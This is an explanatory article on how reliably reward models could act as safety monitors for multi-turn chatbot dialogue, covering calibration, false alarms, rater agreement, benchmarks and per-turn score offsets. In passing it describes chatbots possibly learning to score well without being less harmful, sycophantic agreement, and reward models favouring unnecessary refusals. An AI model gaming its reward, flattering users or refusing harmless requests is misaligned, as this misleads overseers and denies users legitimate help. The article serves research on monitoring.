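# Reward models as safety monitors in multi-turn dialogue: how reliable are they?

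## What is a reward model, and what would it take to use one as a safety monitor?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a chatbot's reply, given the conversation before it. Developers use reward models to train chatbots because people cannot grade every reply a chatbot writes during training. The reward model learns to predict people's judgements and grades the replies in their place, and training then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies earn higher scores. Developers have used this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since developers often want the scores to reflect safety as well as usefulness, the same scores might also help them monitor conversations after a chatbot's release.

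A reward model supplies only a score for each reply. A safety monitor also needs a rule for combining those scores into one verdict on the conversation (an aggregation rule), a threshold, and an action to take when a conversation crosses the threshold, such as ending the exchange or sending it to a human reviewer. What the scores mean depends on how developers produce them.

### From choices to scores

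Most reward models are preference models, which learn from people's choices between two replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected such choices. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, and at every turn (one user message and the assistant's reply to it) they saw two candidate replies, picked one and continued the conversation from it. In one version of the task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which then counted as the worse of the two. A conversation typically yielded about four comparisons. The researchers largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and when they later checked a sample of the choices,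 they agreed with only about 63% of them.

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let x be the conversation so far, y₁ and y₂ the two replies, and r(x, y) the score of a reply. The model assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose one reply scores 2.5 and the other 1.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first reply 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

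To build a preference model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the reply's score. They then train the model on pairs of replies to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Training does this by reducing a penalty of −log σ(gap) for each pair, where the gap is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's score. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen reply scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward. It also cautions that the score represents whatever the annotators were responding to in the replies they saw, and that the formula does not imply that human values lie on one scale.

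### Kinds of reward model

A scalar reward model outputs only a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out a judgement or comparison, often with brief reasoning before the verdict. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes scalar models as stable and light on compute but without explanations, whereas generative models can produce explanations but need more compute as those get longer. One generative model in the paper's comparison wrote about 900 tokens (word fragments) per judgement on a standard benchmark. The paper's own system gives a one-token verdict and writes a reflection only when its confidence is low. Averaged over three benchmarks, it reached 81.1% accuracy, against 76.8% with no reflection and 82.9% with reflection every time. The best scalar model in the comparison reached 79.7%. The gain from written reasoning is modest, and an operator checking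 every turn of every conversation would need the extra compute each time.

Many generative reward models are also difficult to use as monitors because they judge only pairs of replies, and a deployed conversation normally contains one reply per turn. Some developers therefore train judges on single replies. *PaTaRM* (2025) presents a judge that learned to grade single replies and could still compare pairs well when prompted.

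Reward models also differ in which quality they score. When Bai and colleagues trained preference models mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness, each did much worse than chance on the other quality. This is because the two can conflict. For example, a refusal may be both the least harmful and the least helpful answer to a dangerous request. Models trained on a mixture of both kinds of data handled both qualities.

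Meta trained two reward models for its Llama 2 chatbots, one for helpfulness and one for safety, reasoning that a single model would struggle with conflicting objectives (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). *LLAMA 2* gives examples scored on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply that explained how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to explain how to sell customers cars that do not run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. A monitor that flagged replies with low helpfulness scores would have flagged the refusal and missed the Ponzi reply.

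Two later papers also use separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, as Llama 2 did. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains both models on pairs, while *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains its safety model on replies individually labelled safe or unsafe.

Guard classifiers, another family of models, give absolute labels for whether a message or an exchange breaks a safety policy. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, checks for sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, covers 18 guard models, including Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, which can apply user-defined risk categories. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade replies or conversations, without special training for the task. Touvron and colleagues used GPT-4 this way to compare their chatbot with ChatGPT, partly because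 they suspected that their reward model would favour their own chatbot.

These families overlap. *ThinkSafe* (2026) converts the probabilities that a guard classifier assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe" into a number between 0 and 1, and uses that number as a training reward. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a single model that learns both to classify replies as safe or unsafe and to rank them by severity. Such a score can be used for both training and monitoring, provided someone has decided which scores count as acceptable.

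### Training, selection and alarm

In training, the chatbot writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In selection, the chatbot's own parameters don't change. The most common method is best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies to the same message and keeps the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues mostly used 16 replies when they collected data this way, and Touvron and colleagues used the selected replies to train their chatbot.

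Both uses depend on comparing replies. If every reply to a given message scored ten points higher, best-of-N sampling would keep the same reply, and training would in principle push the chatbot in the same direction. Best-of-N sampling also always returns a reply, so if all 16 are harmful, it returns the least bad of them. A safety monitor has the harder task of determining whether the one reply the user received, or the conversation around it, is bad enough to act on.

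This requires scores with a meaningful absolute level, and preference data contain little information about that level. In Meta's safety dataset, annotators preferred a safe reply to an unsafe one in 18% of pairs. Both replies were safe in 47% of pairs and both were unsafe in 35%. In 82% of pairs, then, the choice did not separate safe from unsafe, and a reply preferred in one pair could be unsafe while a reply rejected in another was safe. The Bradley–Terry formula does not supply an absolute level either, because it constrains only the differences between scores and leaves their zero point arbitrary. Bai and colleagues note in passing that preference-model scores are "not directly meaningful", and they compared differences in score instead when they tested their models for gender bias.

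A reward model can therefore rank every pair of replies correctly and still be a poor safety monitor. For example, it might score a safe reply 4 and a harmful reply 2 on one question, then score a safe reply 1 and a harmful reply −1 on another. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold high enough to flag the harmful reply that scored 2 will also flag the safe reply that scored 1.

Most published tests of reward models would not detect this fault. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark that counts a success whenever the better reply outscores the worse one, by any margin. Its safety section has 740 prompts. Some call for a refusal, and others contain alarming words but deserve an answer. High accuracy on these prompts is good evidence that a model scores the better of two replies higher, but it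 can't be used to set a threshold.

Touvron and colleagues are more optimistic. They asked three annotators to rate single replies on a seven-point scale and found that average reward rose with the ratings. They concluded that the score works for single replies even though the model was trained on pairs. But averages can rise while many individual replies fall on the wrong side of a threshold, so the finding only partly supports using the score as an alarm. More direct evidence comes from another experiment, in which they added a second term to the safety model's training that taught it to tell safe replies from unsafe ones by their labels. Accuracy at ranking pairs barely moved, from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe replies that scored below 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Ranking and detection are evidently different skills, since training on absolute labels improved detection far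 more.

A monitor of long conversations also needs scores that are comparable from turn to turn. The two replies in a training pair answer the same conversation at the same point. Because no pair contains one reply from turn 2 and another from turn 12, training doesn't directly put their scores on the same scale. If the score falls from 1 to −1 over ten turns, the assistant may have begun to behave badly, or the user may have moved on to a subject on which every reply scores low. Taking the lowest or average score across a conversation means treating scores from different turns as if they were on the same scale.

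### Hits, false alarms and calibration

Finally, an alarm needs a low rate of false alarms when harm is rare, which training and selection can largely do without. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Setting the threshold to flag more conversations raises both rates, so the true positive rate is of little use on its own. A monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. For a monitor that judges single replies, both rates are calculated over replies instead of conversations.

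For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues treated a reply as unsafe if its safety score was below 0.15. They applied this filter during training, not to deployed conversations, but it works like an alarm. On their safety test set, it caught 55% of the unsafe replies (a recall of 0.55), and 89% of the replies it flagged were unsafe (a precision of 0.89). It would not have flagged the Ponzi reply, which scored 0.21. Touvron and colleagues don't report a false positive rate, but if the test set had the same mix as the full safety dataset, about 44% of its replies were unsafe and the filter flagged about 5% of the safe ones.

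The same filter would be less useful if unsafe replies were rare. Suppose a deployed chatbot writes 100,000 replies, of which 100 are unsafe. With the same two rates, the filter would catch 55 of the unsafe replies and flag more than 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. The real proportion might well be higher, since Meta's safety prompts were adversarial and everyday requests are probably easier to score. For any monitor, though, the rarer the harm, the lower the false positive rate has to be before anyone can act on the flags. Some harms are also rarer and more serious than others, so one threshold is unlikely to suit them all.

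A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For a preference model, this means that when two replies' scores differ by 1, people should prefer the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that their models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated in this sense, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. A safety monitor needs calibrated estimates of risk, so that about 20% of the conversations to which it assigns a 20% risk of harm are harmful. A preference model can be well calibrated on comparisons without estimating the risk of harm at all.

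Guard classifiers do output probabilities, but these are not always accurate. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes existing guard models as overconfident and reports an expected calibration error of 0.0875 for its own model. This measure groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so the model's confidence was off by about nine percentage points on average. Even a well-calibrated monitor needs to be rechecked after deployment, because its probabilities can become inaccurate if harm is more or less common than it was in the test set.

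### What counts as harm

All these measures depend on someone first deciding which conversations are harmful, and "safety-relevant outcome" can mean at least three things. The simplest is a reply that breaks a policy, such as a threat, a slur or dangerous instructions. An annotator can usually recognise such a reply by reading it and the message before it, and most guard classifiers and safety preference datasets focus on this kind of harm.

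A model can also cause harm by helping a user pursue a harmful aim over many turns. Each question may look like ordinary curiosity and each answer may be unobjectionable, so the purpose is clear only from the whole sequence. In that case the label of harmful or safe applies to the conversation, and scoring each reply may miss the harm. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their human evaluation, which rated only the final reply of a multi-turn conversation. They suggest that rating the whole experience would be more interesting.

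The hardest outcome to label is harm to the user's beliefs, decisions or wellbeing. For example, a user who suspects a colleague of plotting against them might raise the subject repeatedly, with the assistant agreeing a little more firmly each time. Every reply is polite and breaks no rule, yet the user may end up believing something false and resigning over it. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, and "disempowerment potential" to mean the broader risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. An outside reader may need facts that aren't in the transcript to label these harms, such as whether the colleague was plotting. The user is best placed to choose between two replies at the time, but may well prefer the harmful one.

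## Do preference-model scores agree with people about which conversations are harmful?

Preference-model scores generally agree with people about which conversations are harmful, but only loosely. The most direct evidence comes from an early Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), which scored 38,961 conversations with a preference model and compared the scores with ratings from the people who had held the conversations.

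### Scores and self-ratings

Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States tried to make a chatbot produce offensive or harmful replies, a kind of testing called red teaming. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. As in the work of Bai and colleagues, the crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn and decided for themselves what counted as harmful. After each conversation, they rated their own success from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). On average, they reported success about 35% of the time.

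The preference model then scored each of the chatbot's replies in light of the preceding conversation, giving lower scores to more harmful replies. Ganguli and colleagues used the lowest score as the score for the whole conversation. If four replies scored 1.2, 0.8, −2.1 and 0.5, for example, the conversation would score −2.1, whereas the mean would be 0.1. The researchers report that using the mean instead did not significantly change their results.

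As expected, the more successful crowdworkers thought they had been, the lower the minimum score tended to be. This trend held in a statistical model that accounted for differences among crowdworkers, the platforms that recruited them and the aims they had described beforehand. But Ganguli and colleagues call the correlation imperfect and report both measures throughout because scores varied widely among conversations with similar ratings. This variation matters more than the trend for a safety monitor, because if many conversations rated 0 score as low as those rated 4, any threshold will either miss many harmful conversations or flag many harmless ones.

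Even this degree of agreement may be overstated. The harmlessness comparisons used to train the preference model came from conversations with one chatbot. Conversations with that chatbot make up 17,739 of the 38,961 in the dataset (about 46%), and the model may have been trained on those before scoring them. The ratings also weren't fully independent of the training data, because the person who rated a conversation had picked the more harmful reply at each turn.

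### Where the two measures part

The crowdworkers talked to four types of chatbot, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters). The plain chatbots were language models given a single example conversation. The prompted chatbots were given 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The third type used best-of-N sampling, generating 16 replies and showing the crowdworker the two that the preference model scored highest. The fourth type was trained with RLHF using the same preference model.

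Preference-model scores and self-ratings both showed little difference between the plain and prompted chatbots, and both showed that best-of-N sampling made a chatbot much harder to provoke. In the scores, RLHF chatbots also became steadily harder to provoke with size, and the largest did as well as the best-of-N chatbot of the same size. But the self-ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of chatbot.

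The disagreement arises with the RLHF chatbots, which were trained to maximise the score. This makes the score less independent for them than for other chatbots, and a weak check on how harmful they are. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that RLHF chatbots should score well by design. The larger ones may really have been less harmful, with self-ratings too noisy to show it, or they may have learned to write replies that scored well without seeming any less harmful to people. The study can't separate these explanations.

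The best-of-N result is some evidence that the scores agree with people. Those chatbots also relied on the preference model, and selecting replies by score made the conversations less harmful according to both the crowdworkers and the preference model's scores. The researchers add, though, that these chatbots tended to be harmless by being evasive.

The two measures may also diverge because a success rating records whether the crowdworker got what they wanted, while the minimum score is supposed to reflect how harmful the worst reply was, whatever the crowdworker wanted. Someone who wanted an insult and someone who wanted advice on committing violence could both give a rating of 4, although the second conversation is more dangerous.

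The preference model did poorly at detecting the crowdworkers' intentions. Before each conversation, the crowdworkers wrote a short description of their plan, which the researchers also scored with the model. The descriptions averaged about 1, while the minimum scores for the conversations centred on 0, so the model rated the plans as less harmful than the worst replies they led to. Ganguli and colleagues point out that the model was trained only on chatbot replies, so human-written text was unlike its training data. An operator could not simply run such a model on a user's messages to detect a harmful aim.

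### How far people agree with one another

Any test of a monitor against human judgement also depends on how consistent that judgement is. To measure that consistency, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 500 conversations with the largest prompted chatbot and 500 with the largest RLHF chatbot, on the same scale from 0 to 4. With the original crowdworker's rating, each conversation had four ratings.

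They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of pairs of ratings that match and Pₑ is the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the five-point scale, kappa was 0.32. This is low partly because Fleiss's kappa counts a 3 and a 4 as full a disagreement as a 0 and a 4. When the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as success and everything else as failure, kappa rose to 0.49. Leaving out the original crowdworker raised it to 0.55, which suggests that people judge their own attempts a little differently than outsiders do. Ganguli and colleagues describe the overall agreement as poor to fair.

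A rough calculation shows how much rater disagreement limits any validation. If each rater calls 35% of conversations successful, two raters would agree 54.5% of the time by chance (0.35² + 0.65²), and a kappa of 0.49 would mean they actually agree about 77% of the time. If we also assume that each conversation is either truly harmful or truly harmless, and that raters make independent mistakes at the same rate on both kinds, then each rater mislabels about 13% of conversations.

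A perfect monitor, which flags every harmful conversation and no harmless ones, would appear to have a true positive rate of only 73% and a false positive rate of 6% if it were judged against a single rater's labels. Real raters' errors are less regular than this example assumes, but they cause the same general problem. When harm is rare, a monitor needs a false positive rate far below 6% to be useful, and we can't tell from labels this noisy whether it has one.

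The loose relationship between scores and self-ratings is therefore weak evidence against the preference model, since much of the variation could come from the raters. Similarly, when Bai and colleagues compared judgements on about 320 pairs of replies, their largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned from crowdworkers' choices. A model that learns from many people can average out some of their individual mistakes.

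Having several people rate each conversation would reduce noise but wouldn't correct mistakes that the raters share. Some crowdworkers asked the chatbot about weapons or chemistry, and Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure they knew enough to judge whether the answers were dangerous. Reviewers without that knowledge could agree and still be wrong. The data also mostly reflect a few people's ideas of harm, since about 50 of the crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the conversations.

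### Agreement on single replies

The evidence is more favourable for judging single replies, which is easier than judging whole conversations. Bai and colleagues measured how often their preference models picked the same reply as crowdworkers at each turn of a conversation. The models were somewhat more accurate on the first turn, and their accuracy was nearly constant after that. This suggests that a few turns of earlier dialogue don't reduce a preference model's accuracy much. But the test doesn't show that scores from different turns are comparable, and with only about four comparisons per conversation, it is weak evidence about conversations of 30 or 50 turns.

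Bai and colleagues expected the good calibration they reported to hold only for conversations like those in the training data, and it worsened at high scores. When both replies in a pair scored well, the preference models less often picked the one people preferred. The final preference model was right on 74% of comparisons from the earliest chatbot, 70% of those from chatbots that used best-of-N sampling and 67% of those from RLHF chatbots. The researchers attribute the decline to good replies being harder to tell apart.

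Low scores matter most for a safety monitor, and the harmlessness data are more plentiful there. Crowdworkers kept choosing the more harmful reply, so their conversations tended to get worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues saw this as a drawback for training, because chatbots could learn from the data what to avoid but not how to respond well to a harmful request. For a monitor, having many examples of bad behaviour should help.

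Bai and colleagues came closest to testing a safety monitor when they scored replies from Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a dataset of a few thousand conversations between people and other chatbots. The dataset labels each chatbot reply as harmful or not harmful, so the test used absolute labels as well as unfamiliar conversations. Harmful replies scored significantly lower, and the researchers concluded that their preference models classified the replies effectively. However, they used only the first chatbot reply in each conversation, so the test was single-turn. They also compared the distributions of scores without choosing a threshold, so the experiment gives no true or false positive rate.

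Bai and colleagues suggested using preference models to filter out bad behaviour, but they tested a different kind of filter, which measured how far a language model's internal activations for a request were from its activations for ordinary requests for help. They reported the filter's AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request is rated more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best version reached about 0.85 with no harmful examples and 0.94 with ten. Because the filter scored requests rather than replies, these figures can't be compared directly with preference-model accuracy, but they suggest that a few labelled examples can improve a detector considerably.

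### Safety in reward-model benchmarks

Later researchers mostly tested reward models on benchmarks of fixed prompts with known better and worse replies. These benchmarks avoid some of the noise in crowdworkers' ratings, but they measure how well a reward model ranks replies rather than how reliably it flags harmful conversations.

The 740 safety prompts in RewardBench, the benchmark by Lambert and colleagues, fall into five sets. Two sets of 100 prompts pair a refusal with a dangerous or offensive reply. XSTest, a dataset about excessive refusal, supplies a set of 154 prompts that should be refused and another of 250 that contain alarming words but should be answered. The remaining 136 prompts come from Do-Not-Answer, a collection of requests that a responsible chatbot should decline. Each test is a choice between two replies, so random guessing would be right half the time.

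Scoring dangerous and harmless prompts separately reveals biases that an average can hide. Lambert and colleagues found that ArmoRM, the best model overall, preferred the refusal on 93% of the dangerous prompts and the answer on 87% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat also preferred the refusal on 93% of the dangerous prompts, but it preferred the answer on only 42% of the harmless ones. UltraRM-13b had the opposite bias, preferring the refusal on only 18% of the dangerous prompts and the answer on 95% of the harmless ones. Used as a monitor, a model like Qwen's would probably flag many helpful answers as harmful, while one like UltraRM would miss much of the harm.

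Scores on RewardBench soon became too high to separate the better models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists safety scores for 11 reward models and judges, all between 85.8% and 92.7%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with newly collected human prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which uses both benchmarks, reports that the new version has 1,865 cases in six subsets, one of them for safety. In all but one subset, each case has one good reply and three worse ones, so random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. This format alone could explain a good part of the drop. If the three comparisons were independent, a model that ranks the good reply above any one worse reply 90% of the time would rank it above all three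 73% of the time.

Reward models still have room to improve on RewardBench 2, the newer benchmark. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports overall scores of 53.2, 68.1 and 74.4 for three reward models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Smaller models with standard training did badly on the safety subset. One with 0.6 billion parameters scored 21.6, slightly below chance, and one with 1.7 billion scored 44.4. A different training method raised the larger model's score to 66.4. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which covers 188 models, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated, meaning it can still distinguish between strong models.

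The benchmark's labels are also open to dispute. Its builders took the safety prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a chatbot should not simply carry out, and used machine-generated labels that people then checked. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags six safety items as questionable, fewer than in any other subset it reviewed. In one, the reply labelled correct refuses on copyright grounds to write a *Game of Thrones* script, while a harmless fan-fiction outline is labelled wrong. Six items would barely change a model's score, but they show that careful builders can still mistake an unnecessary refusal for safe behaviour.

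A reward model that is accurate on a fixed set of replies may become less accurate when the text changes slightly. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tests whether reward models keep their preferences when the text varies as it might in real use. Nearly all the models it tested had serious weaknesses on safety prompts from RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models are sensitive to subtle differences in content but not to differences in style. The RewardBench 2 prompts exposed more weaknesses than those from RM-Bench. This is a concern for monitoring because users phrase things in far more ways than a benchmark can include.

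Neither version of RewardBench tests how well reward models judge whole conversations. The original's only multi-turn data are 6,192 comparisons from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness dataset. These are in a supplementary section that counts for half as much as the others, and the safety section has no multi-turn data. In RewardBench 2, the model chooses among replies to the same prompt.

### Harms that the scores rate mildly

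A preference model that agrees with people overall can still miss particular kinds of harm. In *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) looked for such gaps in the conversations that Ganguli and colleagues had published. They used an algorithm to group 27,596 of the conversations into 38 topics, leaving the rest as outliers. They then matched the topics by hand to the five risk categories in Do-Not-Answer and checked the results against conversations that crowdworkers had tagged.

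The match was good for three categories: malicious use, such as helping someone make drugs; discriminatory or hateful content; and information hazards, in which a chatbot discloses private or safety-critical information. Harandizadeh and colleagues compared the categories' average minimum scores, using only conversations that crowdworkers had given the top success rating, to reduce the effect of differences between chatbots. Information hazards scored higher than the other two, meaning the preference model rated them as less harmful. The estimate is uncertain because only 309 successful conversations were about information hazards, compared with 3,498 about malicious use and 2,128 about discriminatory or hateful content.

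Anthropic had not released the preference model, so Harandizadeh and colleagues trained two regression models on the published conversations to predict its scores, then applied them to 667 Do-Not-Answer prompts. Both models again gave the mildest scores to information hazards. This result offers only limited support because the prompts were requests without replies, and the original preference model had learned to score replies.

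Harandizadeh and colleagues also found that five chatbots mostly refused malicious and hateful requests but tended to answer requests for private information by saying that they didn't know. GPT-4 did so for 77% of the information-hazard prompts. When given adversarial versions of the prompts, the chatbots complied most often with those about information hazards. The researchers take this compliance as a sign that preference models rate such disclosures as less serious. But these chatbots weren't trained with Anthropic's preference model, and one of them, Vicuna, had no RLHF training, so their behaviour reveals little about that model's scores.

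The milder scores may even be partly correct. Ganguli and colleagues checked some of the personal details in their data and found that the chatbot had made up several of the addresses. Disclosing an invented address does much less harm than disclosing a real one. But the two look the same in the text, which makes them hard for a monitor to tell apart, whereas a slur is offensive whether or not the rest of the reply is true.

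Another explanation is that the crowdworkers compared only replies to the same conversation, so they rarely had to decide whether a leaked address was worse than a racist joke. The gap between categories may therefore come partly from arbitrary differences in how the model scores each topic. Either way, a monitor with a single threshold would miss more of the information hazards.

Harandizadeh and colleagues dropped the other two categories, misinformation and harms from interacting with a chatbot (such as emotional dependence), because their groupings agreed poorly with the crowdworkers' tags. Both categories concern what a conversation does to the user, and the study does not estimate how the preference model scores them.

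Bai and colleagues offer a little evidence about misinformation. They tested their preference models on comparisons designed to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The models chose the better reply 86% of the time, while people averaged 75% in another team's test. But in three cases a preference model was confidently wrong, each time favouring a polished, misleading answer over an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the models strongly favoured a fluent explanation of US presidential elections that gave the number of electors as 270 instead of 538 over an admission of not knowing how the elections work.

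## How can scores for single replies be combined into a verdict on a whole conversation?

The simplest ways to combine reply scores are to take the mean, the minimum or the last score. Ganguli and colleagues used the minimum and found that the mean gave similar results, but most of their conversations lasted four turns or fewer. In longer conversations, the three rules can give quite different verdicts. All three also depend on a score meaning the same thing at every turn, which preference training does not guarantee.

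### Why scores from different turns may not be comparable

Let x again be the conversation so far, including the user's latest message, and let y₁ be the reply that people chose over y₂. Now add an offset c(x) to every score. The offset can depend on the conversation so far but not on the reply. The training penalty for the pair, −log σ(gap), becomes

−log σ([r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)]) = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

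The offset cancels in every pair, so the total training loss stays the same whatever function c is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, makes this point about adding one constant to all scores. A single constant would not harm a monitor, because the operator could move the threshold by the same amount. But the offset can differ from one x to the next, and x changes at every turn of a conversation, so each turn can have its own offset. At turn 1, x is the user's opening message, and at turn 2 it is the first exchange plus a new message.

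For any conversation with one reply per turn, and any list of numbers of the same length, some reward model would give exactly those numbers as scores and fit the preference data as well as the original model, because c(x) can make up the difference at each turn. A steady fall in the scores could therefore come entirely from a fall in the offsets, without any effect on the training loss.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that when several reward models score the same reply, the minimum or median of their scores is meaningless if the models have different offsets. The minimum over the turns of one conversation has the same weakness, even with only one reward model.

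The offsets in real reward models aren't arbitrary. A model computes every score with the same weights, and its training starts from a language model that already represents similar texts in similar ways. What it learns about insults at turn 2 should therefore carry over to turn 12. Developers also commonly penalise large weights and train only briefly, which discourages extreme offsets. These constraints probably explain why the minimum scores in Ganguli and colleagues' study tracked the crowdworkers' ratings at all.

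But the constraints only make similar conversations likely to get similar offsets, without pushing those offsets to zero. Scores could still shift with a conversation's length or subject without raising the training loss. Some of these shifts might be useful, since a conversation about weapons gives a chatbot more opportunities to do harm than one about gardening. An operator couldn't tell the useful shifts from the rest by looking at the scores alone.

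### Putting the scores on one scale

Eisenstein and colleagues handled the offsets by adding a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂))². An offset shifts this sum by 2c(x), so it no longer cancels. The penalty pulls the midpoint of each pair's scores towards zero, which suited their aim of combining several models. It is less helpful to a monitor, because two harmful replies whose scores differ by 2 would tend to get about 1 and −1, and so would two safe replies with the same gap. The better harmful reply would then score as high as the better safe one. Pairs of harmful replies would be common, since both replies were unsafe in 35% of the pairs in Meta's safety data.

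Training on absolute labels fixes this more directly. If annotators label a reply at turn 2 safe and a reply at turn 12 unsafe, a model trained to predict those labels can't shift its scores freely, because the shift would make its predictions worse. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the scores of models trained this way can be combined without adjustment. Training on labels needn't make a model worse at ranking replies. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared models trained on individual ratings with models trained on pairwise comparisons of the same replies. The models trained on ratings performed much better on general reward-model benchmarks, although earlier work with models of about 70 billion parameters had found little difference. Those benchmarks don't measure how well either kind of model would work as a safety monitor.

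An operator who can't retrain the reward model might add a calibration layer, a small model that converts scores into probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends one for any use that needs calibrated confidence, such as blocking unsafe replies. But a layer that takes only the score as input won't remove the offsets. If a score of −0.5 indicates harm in one conversation and a dull but harmless reply in another, the layer must give both the same intermediate probability. It would also need the conversation, or at least the turn number and subject, as input.

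The offset also disappears if the monitor compares each reply with a reference reply to the same conversation:

d(x, y) = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref).

The reference could come from a chatbot that the operator trusts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(d) is the predicted probability that people would prefer the actual reply to the reference, and it has the same meaning at every turn. However, the operator has to generate and score an extra reply each turn, and the comparison fails when the reference has the same fault as the reply. For example, if a user has spent 20 turns building up a false belief, and the monitored chatbot and the trusted one both endorse it when given those turns, d will be close to zero.

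Finally, annotators could compare replies from different conversations. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory doesn't require both replies to answer the same prompt, and that comparing across prompts can improve the annotations because the replies tend to differ more in quality. This could help a monitor because the offsets no longer cancel. The gap now includes c(x₁) − c(x₂), so training constrains how scores from the two conversations compare. Annotators would find these comparisons harder, though, because the two replies may involve different kinds of harm.

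### One conversation under three rules

Suppose the replies in a five-turn conversation score 1.2, 0.8, 0.3, −0.4 and −0.2, with lower scores meaning more harmful. The mean is 0.34, the minimum is −0.4 and the last score is −0.2. If the operator flags a conversation when its mean is below 0.2, or when its minimum or last score is below −0.5, none of the three rules flags this one. The mean needs a higher threshold because averaging smooths out low scores.

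Lowering the fifth turn's offset by 1 reduces the last reply's score from −0.2 to −1.2 but doesn't change how well the model fits its training comparisons.

| Rule | Threshold | Original value | Value after the shift | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.14 | changes to flagged |
| Minimum | −0.5 | −0.4 | −1.2 | changes to flagged |
| Last score | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1.2 | changes to flagged |

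All three verdicts change, although the conversation is the same. The lowest-scoring turn is now the fifth instead of the fourth, so a human reviewer who started at the lowest score would read a different reply first. The mean changes least because the shift is averaged over five turns, but an offset in every turn's score would change the mean by the full offset.

Some rules give more weight to the direction of the scores. *SKG-Eval* (2026), a system for grading the quality of dialogues, avoids the plain mean on the grounds that it rates conversations that get worse too high and those that improve too low. It weights later turns more heavily and adds a term for the slope of the scores. If each turn in the example counted twice as much as the one before, the original mean would drop from 0.34 to about −0.08, which reflects the decline much better. But a slope is especially sensitive to offsets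 that change with length. The straight line that best fits the original scores falls by 0.4 per turn, and after the shift in the fifth offset it falls by 0.6.

### The harm that each rule misses

The mean score can hide a single terrible reply. If 49 replies in a 50-turn conversation score 1 and one scores −4, the mean is 0.9, which is higher than many conversations score in their harmless opening turns. The minimum score catches the bad reply, but it also tends to fall as conversations get longer, because there are more chances for a low score. If scores for harmless replies were independent and normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of five would average about −0.2 and the lowest of 50 about −1.2. A threshold chosen on short conversations would therefore flag many harmless long ones.

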